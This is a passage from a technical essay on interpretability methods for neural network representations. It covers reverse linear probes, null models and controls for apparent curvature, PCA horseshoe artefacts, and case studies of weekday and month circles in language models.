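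They did not think there was always a correct choice of labels. If a neuron in a model that computes gravitational force encodes the square of a distance, the model represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. They wrote that which of the two is the natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

### Predicting activations from the concept

Even when the labels are natural ones, a successful linear probe can be weak evidence. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a wide enough network with random weights also passes the test. Suppose that each feature in the network is a random function of the input with size at most K. Suppose also that the concept's value equals a weighted average over all possible random features, with weights whose mean square is at most R². A network with d features contains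 a random sample of the terms in that average. Like any sample average, it gets closer to the true value as the sample grows, and its mean squared error is at most

K²R²/d.

With enough features, a linear probe can therefore read the concept as accurately as the researcher likes, although the network has learned nothing.

Their remedy is to run the prediction in reverse. They fit a linear map from the concept's values to the activations and measure the share of the activations' total variance that it explains, which they call the reverse R². As an example, take a representation that stores k concepts in k coordinates with variance 1 and fills M other coordinates with unrelated variation of variance s². A linear probe reads the concepts perfectly, but the reverse R² is

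k / (k + s²M).

With two concepts and 198 other coordinates of variance 1, it is 0.01.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on a simulation in which the two concepts were the coordinates of a random point in a square. They passed the point through 256 random cosine functions and then through a network with 1,024 features. They left one version of the network untrained and trained the others to output the point's coordinates through a linear readout. To test generalisation, they also trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out.

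| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Ordinary R², outer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The reverse test can distinguish the three networks, which an ordinary linear probe cannot do. When the researchers plotted the features, the square formed a saddle in the untrained network and a flat plane in the network trained with weight decay. Their explanation is that reading a concept from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights, which weight decay discourages, so training moves the concepts into the directions of greatest variance.

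They then applied the test to six pretrained vision models, using cartoon scenes in which they controlled the positions of four people and two animals. Each scene has twelve position coordinates, so a linear function of them can explain at most as much variance as the first twelve principal components. The last column of the table gives the reverse R² as a share of this maximum. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained model first, then for the same architecture with random weights.

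| Model | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |

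Pretraining made a much larger difference to the reverse R² than to the ordinary one, but even the best model was far below the ceiling. Within the DINOv3 family, positions tended to be easier to decode from the larger models' activations, but they explained less of the variance in those activations. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, two of the models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for random weights.

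However, a high reverse R² isn't always a sign of learning. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple images of one object, the base DINOv3 model scored 0.11 and its random counterpart scored 0.67. The raw pixels scored 0.84, because simple factors such as colour and size account for most of the variation in such images. The result also depended on how the factors were encoded. The random network scored 0.56 higher when the cyclic factors were encoded as sines and cosines, but the pretrained model scored 0.08 higher when every factor was a plain index number.

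The weekday circle shows how this affects curved concepts. Predicting the circle's two coordinates from the day number gives a reverse R² of 0.33. The maximum for a single number is 0.5 because the circle varies equally along two axes, so the day number reaches 66 per cent of the maximum. Predicting the coordinates from the sine and cosine of the day's angle gives a reverse R² of 1. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a concept encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low score, and suggest estimating intrinsic dimension as one way to tell the cases apart.

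Other concepts in the same activations also lower the reverse R². Adding a month circle of radius 1 in a separate plane halves the reverse R² for the day number to 0.17, and it would also halve the score if the days lay on a straight line with the same variance. A researcher studying curvature should therefore run the reverse test on centroids, where most of the variation from other concepts averages out. Any variance still unexplained must come from bending, uneven spacing or remaining noise.

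### Removing a linear signal and finding it again

Researchers sometimes subtract the part of the activations that a concept predicts linearly, then probe the remainder for something else. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) did this with networks that predict molecular properties. He removed everything that a molecule's composition (the proportions of its elements and its number of atoms) predicted linearly. As a check, he probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe recovered nothing, with an R² of about −0.003, but gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.68 to 0.95 across six models.

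The same thing happens on the weekday circle. Subtracting from each day's point its best linear prediction based on the day number removes all linear correlation with the day number. But the seven points are still in different places, so a nonlinear probe can identify every day.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of analysis. That makes sense for finding out what a representation contains besides composition, since the trees' scores would also reflect information that the researcher meant to remove. But the same scores can be useful to a researcher looking for curvature. Average atomic mass is a linear function of the element proportions, so the trees must have picked up a nonlinear trace of composition in the activations. A curved representation of composition would leave such a trace, but so would a representation of molecular shape, because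 the elements in a molecule limit the shapes it can take.

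## Checking that the curvature is not an artefact

A distance ratio above 1 or a curved PCA plot is weak evidence that a network represents a concept along a curve, because random points can produce either. Seven weekday centroids in unrelated positions have a larger distance ratio than seven on a circle, and the PCA plot of a random walk is a smooth arch. Before interpreting a measurement, a researcher needs to know what the same procedure gives on a null model, which is artificial or shuffled data without the structure being tested for.

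### What random points and random walks give

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a path takes m steps of length 1 in random directions. The squared distance between its ends is the sum of the squared steps plus the dot products between different steps, which are close to zero. The distance is therefore about √m, and

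distance ratio ≈ m/√m = √m.

In a three-step random walk, the ratio of path length to the straight-line distance between the ends is about 1.73. Independent random points give a higher ratio, about 3, because in many dimensions they are all about equally far apart, so three steps between them cover about three times the distance from start to end.

The table gives the ratio for days three apart in five arrangements of the seven weekdays, with straight segments joining the days. For the random arrangements, we assume the space has many dimensions.

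| Arrangement | Distance ratio | Turn at each day | Variance in first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0° | 100% |
| Circle | 1.34 | 51° | 100% |
| Random walk | 1.73 | 90° | 80% |
| Random walk that returns to its start | 2.12 | 100° | 66% |
| Independent random points | 3.00 | 120° | 33% |

The weekday ring is straighter than any of the random arrangements, so the right null model depends on the claim. If the days bend away from a straight line, the measured ratio should be higher than for a straight line with the same noise. If the model arranges the days along a smooth curve, the ratio should be lower than for a set of random points or a random walk. A ratio of 3 would be evidence against both a straight line and a ring.

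### Why PCA draws arches and circles

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what PCA returns for a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps. At step t of n, the coordinate along the k-th component is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n),

and that component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three shares are 61, 15 and 7 per cent. Writing θ for πt/n, the first coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1. The second coordinate is therefore a quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives a cubic wave.

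Sequences other than random walks can also produce these waves. PCA can be computed from the eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between the centred points. If the similarity of two points depends only on how many places apart they are in the sequence, every diagonal of this matrix is constant, and its eigenvectors are approximately sine and cosine waves. A random walk produces similar waves because the inverse of its matrix has nearly constant diagonals, and a matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors. When similarity falls off gradually with separation, the slowest waves have the most variance, so they are the first components. Su-Chan Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, found a similar link between principal components and Fourier waves in physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid.

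For a cycle such as the week, the waves are exact and the plot is a circle. Suppose each day shares one feature with the day before and another with the day after, and has nothing in common with the other four days:

x_k = (e_k + e_{k+1})/√2,

where e₀ to e₆ are perpendicular unit vectors and e₇ is e₀ again. The first two principal components show seven equally spaced points on a perfect circle, with 65 per cent of the variance. But all days that are not neighbours are exactly √2 apart, and the ratio for days three apart is 2.12 instead of 1.34. A researcher who looked only at the plot could not distinguish this arrangement from the weekday circle. The ratio in the full space and the share of variance outside the plot both reveal the difference.

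Statisticians call the arch a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. Multidimensional scaling gives the same picture as PCA when it uses straight-line distances. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings that change smoothly over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's paper on "phantom oscillations", which shows that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. They warn that very different data sets can have similar principal components.

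The points of a random walk do not lie on a straight line, so an arch does not misrepresent them. But an arch is weak evidence, because almost any slowly varying sequence produces one.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varies one concept at a time in a fixed template and finds curved PCA plots. It then intervenes on the model, steering it along smooth paths between centroids. On tasks such as naming a colour from its hex code, the outputs changed smoothly and predictably. This is evidence that positions along the path affect the model's behaviour, although, as with the weekday splines, straight segments between neighbouring centroids might have worked as well.

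### Choosing a control

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for apparent curvature. The last column gives an example of what a control cannot exclude.

| Control | Explanation tested | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled value labels | The shape is unrelated to the concept | A straight line of values |
| Flat Gaussian data with the same covariance | Sample size, dimension and settings of the method | Separate flat clusters |
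| Random paths with the same step lengths | Steps in independent random directions | Steps that favour a few directions |
| Synthetic lines and curves with the measured noise | Sampling noise | Another concept correlated with the labels |
| Split-half and held-out fits | A curve fitted to noise | Effects common to both halves |
| Untrained network | Architecture and input text | A curve learned for a related concept |
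| Correction for path length | Different numbers of steps | Other differences between long and short paths |

### Shuffled labels and flat data

One way to shuffle labels is to reassign the days among the individual prompts before averaging, which shows how far apart the centroids would be by chance. In the earlier noise example (a scatter of σ = 1 and seven prompts per day), shuffled centroids would typically be 0.76 apart. With the correct labels, the distance would be 1.02 for neighbouring days and 2.02 for days three apart. The shuffled centroids would also be about equally far from one another, so the distance ratio would be near 3.

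To test whether the calendar order matters, a researcher can keep the centroids fixed and shuffle only their order. Seven days can form 360 different closed loops, ignoring direction and starting day. On the weekday circle, the calendar order gives the shortest loop, and a random order gives one 68 per cent longer on average. A random order has a 1 in 360 chance of giving the shortest loop, or about 0.3 per cent. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with seven days, however many prompts the researcher collects.

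Flat Gaussian data are most useful for clouds of single activations. The researcher generates as many artificial points as there are real ones, with the same covariance, and runs the entire procedure on them, including any dimension reduction and the same number of neighbours in a graph. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, drawing new points from the estimated covariance adds sampling error a second time. A simple alternative is to put the centred activations in the rows of a matrix X and replace X with QX, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix that leaves the vector of all ones unchanged. Then

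(QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX,

so the covariance is exactly the same. Each new row is a weighted sum of many activations, which makes the cloud nearly Gaussian and destroys any curve. Repeating this with many random matrices gives a range of results to compare with the real one.

If the result for the real activations falls outside that range, they differ from a flat Gaussian cloud. They could still form several flat clusters, so the researcher should also repeat the measurement on artificial flat clusters with the sizes and positions found in the real data.

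### Known curves with the measured noise

For a handful of centroids, the most direct test of bending is to simulate both straight and curved arrangements. The researcher places the values on a straight line and on circles or arcs of several radii, adds noise like that in the real activations, averages the same number of prompts per value, and measures the ratio as before. In the noise example, the ratio for days three apart is 1.15 on a straight line and 1.51 on the circle.

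The simulation must use the true spacing between centroids, which is smaller than the observed spacing because noise increases the measured distances. Subtracting 2σ²/n from the squared observed distance corrects for this, and reduces the distance between neighbouring days from 1.02 to 0.868. A simulation that started from 1.02 would count the noise twice and give a straight-line ratio of 1.11 instead of 1.15.

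The noise should come from the data. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured the variance of activations in three language models doing addition. Outside the subspace that encoded a given concept, the largest variance was on average 6 to 8 times the level expected from equal, independent noise in every direction, so adding such noise would be unrealistic. A better method is to subtract each activation's centroid, shuffle the remainders, and add them to the synthetic points. With seven prompts per day, the remainders need scaling up by 8 per cent, because each centroid lies slightly too close to the activations it averages.

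Simulating curves also shows how large a bend a method could have missed. With the same noise and spacing, a row of seven days has an end-to-end ratio of about 1.17 if it is straight and 1.29 if it bends through a quarter turn. If the ratio varies by more than this difference across repeated simulations of the straight row, a measured ratio of 1.2 does not rule out a quarter-turn bend.

### Split halves and held-out days

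Splitting the prompts into two halves can remove the effect of noise without simulation. Let a₁ and b₁ be the centroids of two days in one half, and a₂ and b₂ their centroids in the other. If the errors in the two halves are independent, then on average

(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂) = ‖μₐ − μ_b‖²,

where μₐ and μ_b are the true means. Multiplying a difference by itself, as in an ordinary squared distance, would also square its error. The estimate can be negative when two values are very close, and averaging over many random splits makes it more stable. Prompts from the same template should stay in the same half, since otherwise both halves contain the same template effects.

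Testing fits on held-out data checks the shape as well as the distances. A researcher can fit a line and a curve to half the data and compare their errors on the other half. A curve that followed noise will do badly there. A stricter test leaves out a whole concept value, such as Tuesday. If the days are evenly spaced on a line, Tuesday lies halfway between Monday and Wednesday. With 100 prompts per day and σ = 1, the midpoint is typically 0.12 from Tuesday's centroid if the days are on a line and 0.40 if they are on the unit circle. With seven prompts per day, the errors are 0.46 and 0.60, which are hard to tell apart.

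Neither method removes a confound present in all the prompts. If the starting month is correlated with the answer, as in the month questions described earlier, both halves will contain the same false ring.

### Untrained networks and invented categories

Comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of a shape comes from the inputs and the architecture. At the untrained network's embedding layer, each weekday token has an independent random vector, so the days are about equally far apart and the distance ratio is near 3. A ring has a lower ratio, so a trained network with a ratio below the untrained one's can be better evidence of a learned curve than one with a ratio above it.

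Tests with random concepts and untrained weights have undermined one prominent geometric result. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents categories as polytopes, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra whose corners are the members of a category. It also derives a link between concept hierarchies and perpendicular directions, and tests these ideas on Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* used the original code for the Gemma analysis and found polytopes and near-perpendicular directions even for nonsense categories and an untrained unembedding matrix. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.

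The polytopes are a consequence of having many dimensions. Any seven points in general position are the corners of a six-dimensional simplex, the equivalent of a tetrahedron, so seven random vectors form a polytope just as seven weekdays do. The perpendicular directions follow largely from whitening, which makes token vectors as close to perpendicular as it can. A simplified version of the essay's argument uses three tokens with exactly perpendicular unit vectors a, b and c. If a researcher invents a category that contains them and represents it by their average m = (a + b + c)/3, then

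m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The category vector is perpendicular to the step from the category to its member, whatever the tokens mean. In Gemma, the two are only approximately perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, because the vocabulary is much larger than the model's 2,048 dimensions.

This shows that perpendicularity and polytopes cannot distinguish a representation of animals as a hierarchy from an arbitrary grouping of words. The model may still have such a representation. Better evidence for it would be a cosine much closer to zero than 0.02, or a property that only real categories have.

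### Random paths across layers

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) compares the path of a word's activation from layer to layer with random paths that have the same step lengths. The results therefore do not concern the shape of a concept. The study used a noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and generated 1,000 random paths per word. The table shows the average distance ratio between the first and last layer for some of the models.

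| Model | Steps | Real paths | Random paths | √steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 12 | 5.29 | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| DeBERTa, base | 12 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 3.46 |
| BERT, large | 24 | 10.07 | 4.72 | 4.90 |
| RoBERTa, large | 24 | 5.05 | 4.62 | 4.90 |

The random ratios are slightly below √steps when the steps have similar lengths, and further below when a few steps are much longer than the rest, as in DeBERTa. Random steps would produce most of the 5.05 ratio in RoBERTa, which would look like strong bending without this control. The paper states that the real ratio was significantly higher than the random ratio in all cases, but in the small version of DeBERTaV3 it was 0.10 lower, with a p-value of 1.00.

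A path exceeds the random ratio only if its later steps partly undo its earlier ones. In base BERT, an average cosine between steps as slight as about −0.05 would account for the difference. A path can double back in a flat space, for example if later layers erase information that earlier ones wrote into the residual stream. The excess therefore need not mean that the embedding space is curved, although Di Sipio and colleagues interpret it as evidence of curvature, by analogy with general relativity.

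Another test counted turns of less than 80 or more than 100 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never produce such angles, and real paths produced many. But a turn of less than 80 degrees makes a path straighter than a random one, so the combined count does not measure bending. The random paths were also generated as if all directions were equally likely. If the steps were random but confined to 20 dimensions, about 45 per cent of the angles would fall outside the range from 80 to 100 degrees. Building each artificial path from the steps of different words, one from each layer, would preserve the directions that are more common in the model.

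### Correcting for path length

The random-walk ratio grows with the number of steps, so a longer path looks more bent even if nothing else changes. This also affects comparisons between concepts. Independent random points give a ratio of 3 for weekdays three apart and 6 for months six apart, so the months would look twice as bent.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show how much this can matter. They compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic. They recorded every tenth activation at fixed layers as a model wrote out its reasoning, then calculated the path's directness. Directness, the inverse of the distance ratio, is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path length. For a random walk of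 N steps it is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it.

On the programming problems, paths were less direct when the problem was harder, with a median correlation of −0.73 between directness and difficulty in the reasoning models. But models also write more on harder problems. The researchers therefore fitted directness as a linear function of log N, where N is the number of tokens written, and correlated the residuals with difficulty. The median correlation changed to +0.41 in the reasoning models and was −0.04 in the ordinary ones. In the reasoning models, then, paths on harder problems tended to be more direct than the length of those paths would predict.

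The difference between the two kinds of model was clearest in programming. In mathematics, the corrected medians were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary models, and in logic they were +0.26 and +0.24. The size of the programming effect depended on how the researchers adjusted for length. A correction based on 1/√N gave results close to those of the original correction, but the results for directness were less stable when the researchers grouped paths by length or took logarithms of both quantities.

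Sometimes the researcher also chooses the number of steps in the path. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, used saved checkpoints to measure how directly a network's representation changes over training. Adding checkpoints can only lengthen the measured path, so she repeated every test of path length with fewer of them. For a concept with many values, such as age, the equivalent check is to recompute the ratio using every second or third centroid. This barely changes the ratio for a smooth curve, but noticeably shortens a path that noise has lengthened.

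### Several controls on the same shapes

Kumar and colleagues applied a series of controls to representations of numbers in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The models solved additions and multiplications of numbers up to 99, and the researchers read the activations at the equals sign. They studied concepts such as the digits of the answer and the carry, at five layers and with three kinds of preprocessing. Each shape had to pass four tests:

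1. The centroids had to vary more in at least one direction than they did in 99 per cent of 1,000 label shuffles.
2. A named shape, such as a circle or helix, had to fit better than a cubic curve. The strictest grade also required a low error on held-out data and a further permutation test.
3. The shape had to be more than a by-product of related concepts. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a pattern for the last digit could come from the product 21.
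4. Removing the directions that the shape occupied had to change the score of the correct answer by more than removing random subspaces of the same size did.

Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept passed the first test. The third test was the hardest. The researchers classified 81 per cent of the 1,330 shapes tested as inherited from related concepts. Only 46 shapes passed all four tests at the strictest grade.

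The figure of 81 per cent probably overstates how many shapes are inherited from related concepts. For the third test, the researchers removed all directions associated with the related concepts, which took out 85 to 89 per cent of the variance on average for the main concepts. They counted a shape as inherited if its advantage over the cubic curve fell at all, but a shape that belonged to the concept itself would also lose some of its advantage if it overlapped with the removed directions. Inherited shapes were about as likely as the others to affect the model's answer (42 and 41 per cent), so a shape can matter to the computation even if it is inherited.

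## Weekdays and months as test cases

Weekdays and months are among the most closely studied examples of curved representations in language models. Researchers still disagree about whether the points between adjacent days on the weekday curve represent anything.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues were searching for any features with more than one dimension, not for weekdays in particular. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Two perpendicular directions could describe every point on a circle, but both would be active at most points, which training penalises. The autoencoder does better with many directions spread around the circle and only a few active at a time. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so clustering the dictionary by similarity should group them.

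The researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster's directions alone, ran PCA on the result and inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three of these showed circles, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other clear examples. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active. This strength also set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

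### Two tests for splitting a feature

A two-dimensional plot can also show two unrelated features side by side. Real data rarely meet either of Engels and colleagues' conditions for a reducible feature exactly (independent coordinates, or parts that never occur together), so they measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the two coordinates after a rotation, I is their mutual information (the number of bits that one reveals about the other), and the minimum is over all rotations. It is 0 if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is

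M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

with the maximum over all directions v and offsets c. This is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, and the researchers set ε to 0.1. If the plane contained two one-dimensional features that never occurred together, every point would lie on one of two lines, and the share would be large.

For seven exact points on the weekday circle, the separability index is 1.95 bits. The mixture index is 2/7, or 29 per cent, because no such band contains more than two of the days. If the days lay on two lines instead, at least four would share a line and the mixture index would be at least 57 per cent.

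Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S(1 − M), averaged over several planes. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. These ranks are evidence that the features do not split, but the evidence for a circle comes from the plots, because neither index tests for one. For example, seven exact points scattered irregularly over a plane would have a separability index of 2.52 bits, higher than the ring's.

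### Changing the day

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, although it has circles for both concepts.

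They then edited the activation at the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a unit circle, moved the activation to another day's position on that circle, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both larger models, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

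Like the circular probe for digits, a map fitted to five components could place the days near a circle in almost any order. The plane from the autoencoder cluster is a better test because the clustering did not use the day labels. In layer 8 of Mistral, edits in that plane left the new answer's score an average of 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for edits in the fitted plane. When the researchers applied the same two planes at layer 6, the difference was 2.32 for the cluster plane, but edits in the fitted plane had almost no effect.

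In another experiment, they placed the activation at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2 in the plane. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle. This shows that later layers use the plane to determine the day, but not that the positions between days mean anything. Recording only the top answer would divide the plane into seven sectors whether or not they did.

### Why word statistics produce a circle

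A model can acquire a circle of months without learning any calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often months appear near each other in text. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. The quantity

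M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

is positive when the words occur together more often than chance predicts. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn vectors whose dot products approximate M_ij. In Wikipedia, the value for two months depends mostly on the interval between them, so January and February score about the same as November and December. The circle follows in four steps:

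1. Write C(d) for the value of M for two months d apart. The 12 × 12 table of values then has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time.
2. Multiply this table by a wave that takes the value cos(2πkj/12) at month j. Because the rows are shifted copies, the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), with the sum over d from 0 to 11. The matching sine wave has the same constant.
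3. These waves are therefore the principal components of the month vectors. For k from 1 to 5, month j has the coordinates √(λ_k/6) cos(2πkj/12) and √(λ_k/6) sin(2πkj/12).
4. Since C falls smoothly as the interval grows, λ₁ is the largest constant, and the first two components show a circle. The next wave goes round twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

The predicted shapes resembled those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test on a corpus of 17 million words. The average value for each interval predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The paper also extends the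 theory to other symmetries, such as those of the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales.

The theory implies that the curve through the months can bend more than a plot of two components shows. Karkada and colleagues found that C decays roughly exponentially with the interval. If the decay is slow and the model has enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the squared distance between months m apart is proportional to m(12 − m), as in a random walk that returns to its start. For months six apart, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance would be √11, or about 3.3, compared with 1.55 for twelve points on a flat circle. A faster decay would raise the ratio further, towards 6.

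Real embeddings may be smoother than this. The exponential curve does not fit a month's co-occurrence with itself, which affects every distance, and a model with fewer dimensions drops the higher-frequency waves. Measuring the ratio in the full space would show how much of the crookedness remains.

The circle is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to chance level and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They excluded May because it is also a verb, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near December than near August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

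This account explains how GPT-2 can have circles for weekdays and months without being able to answer questions about them. It also implies that finding a circle in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

### Scoring a circle against other shapes

Finding a circle by eye leaves open whether another shape would fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, score several candidate shapes against the same activations. The researcher first specifies each shape by the distance d(y, y′) it implies between two concept values. For a circle, with dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the chord

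d(y, y′) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |y − y′|.

For a line it is δ, and for separate clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The method then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over pairs of activations xᵢ and xⱼ. W projects the activations into three dimensions. The score is the stress on held-out activations,

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²,

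which is 0 for a perfect fit.

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fitted activations in small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and in two larger Llama models. For example, some prompts gave three people's birthdays and asked who was the oldest. A circle fitted calendar dates best in all three families. When the prompt instead asked which person was born in spring, the activations at the date tokens still formed a circle, but those at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters. The curvature measured for a concept can therefore depend on the question and the token.

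Durations from one day to four years fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, as did frequencies such as "every day" or "every five months". The researchers warn that this may be because their own labels were logarithmically spaced.

A linear map cannot bend a straight line, so if a circle fits much better than a line, the values probably do not lie on a line. A good linear fit doesn't show that the values do lie on a line, because W, like a linear probe, can remove a bend by picking out the axis of a helix. For weekdays, the test would also have to hold out whole days, for the same reason as with circular probes.

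The good fit for dates also does not show that the model spreads dates along the arcs between months. If it represented only the month, as twelve tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle, the stress would be about 0.011. The best fits for the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B had higher stress, about 0.06 and 0.04 (taking the paper's logarithms as natural).

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the activations in the first layer. Noise in the fitted subspace lowered accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace contains the date, but not what shape the dates form, because noise that obscures the date would lower accuracy whether the dates lay on a circle or in clusters.

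### Seven spokes or a continuous ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested directly whether the space between weekdays in a model's activations is meaningful. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted a periodic cubic spline through the seven weekday centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for steering.

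The first experiment relied on earlier findings that small changes to naturally occurring activations tend to have little effect on later layers, while changes to unnatural ones have more. The researchers moved the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 around the ring in equal steps. The model's outputs changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also computed the Jacobian of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

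The contrast was large only for movement along the ring. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 |

Some of this pattern could come from the outputs, since "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate tokens and the model's output has to switch between them somewhere. When the researchers excluded weekday names from the outputs, the pattern weakened but kept its seven peaks. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. Layer 2 is also very close to the input, so an activation at a weekday token probably represents little besides which of the seven words it is.

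The next experiment tested whether the time of day, the most obvious candidate for a value between two days, moves the activation around the weekday ring. The prompts had the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times. If the hours of each day filled its seventh of the ring, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees ahead of noon. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Later times moved the activation towards the next day, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour elsewhere, since 99.8 per cent of the variation among hours lies outside the weekday plane.

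The small shifts along the ring also had no measurable effect on predicted times. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the direction that separates early from late times, with its component along the ring removed, changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

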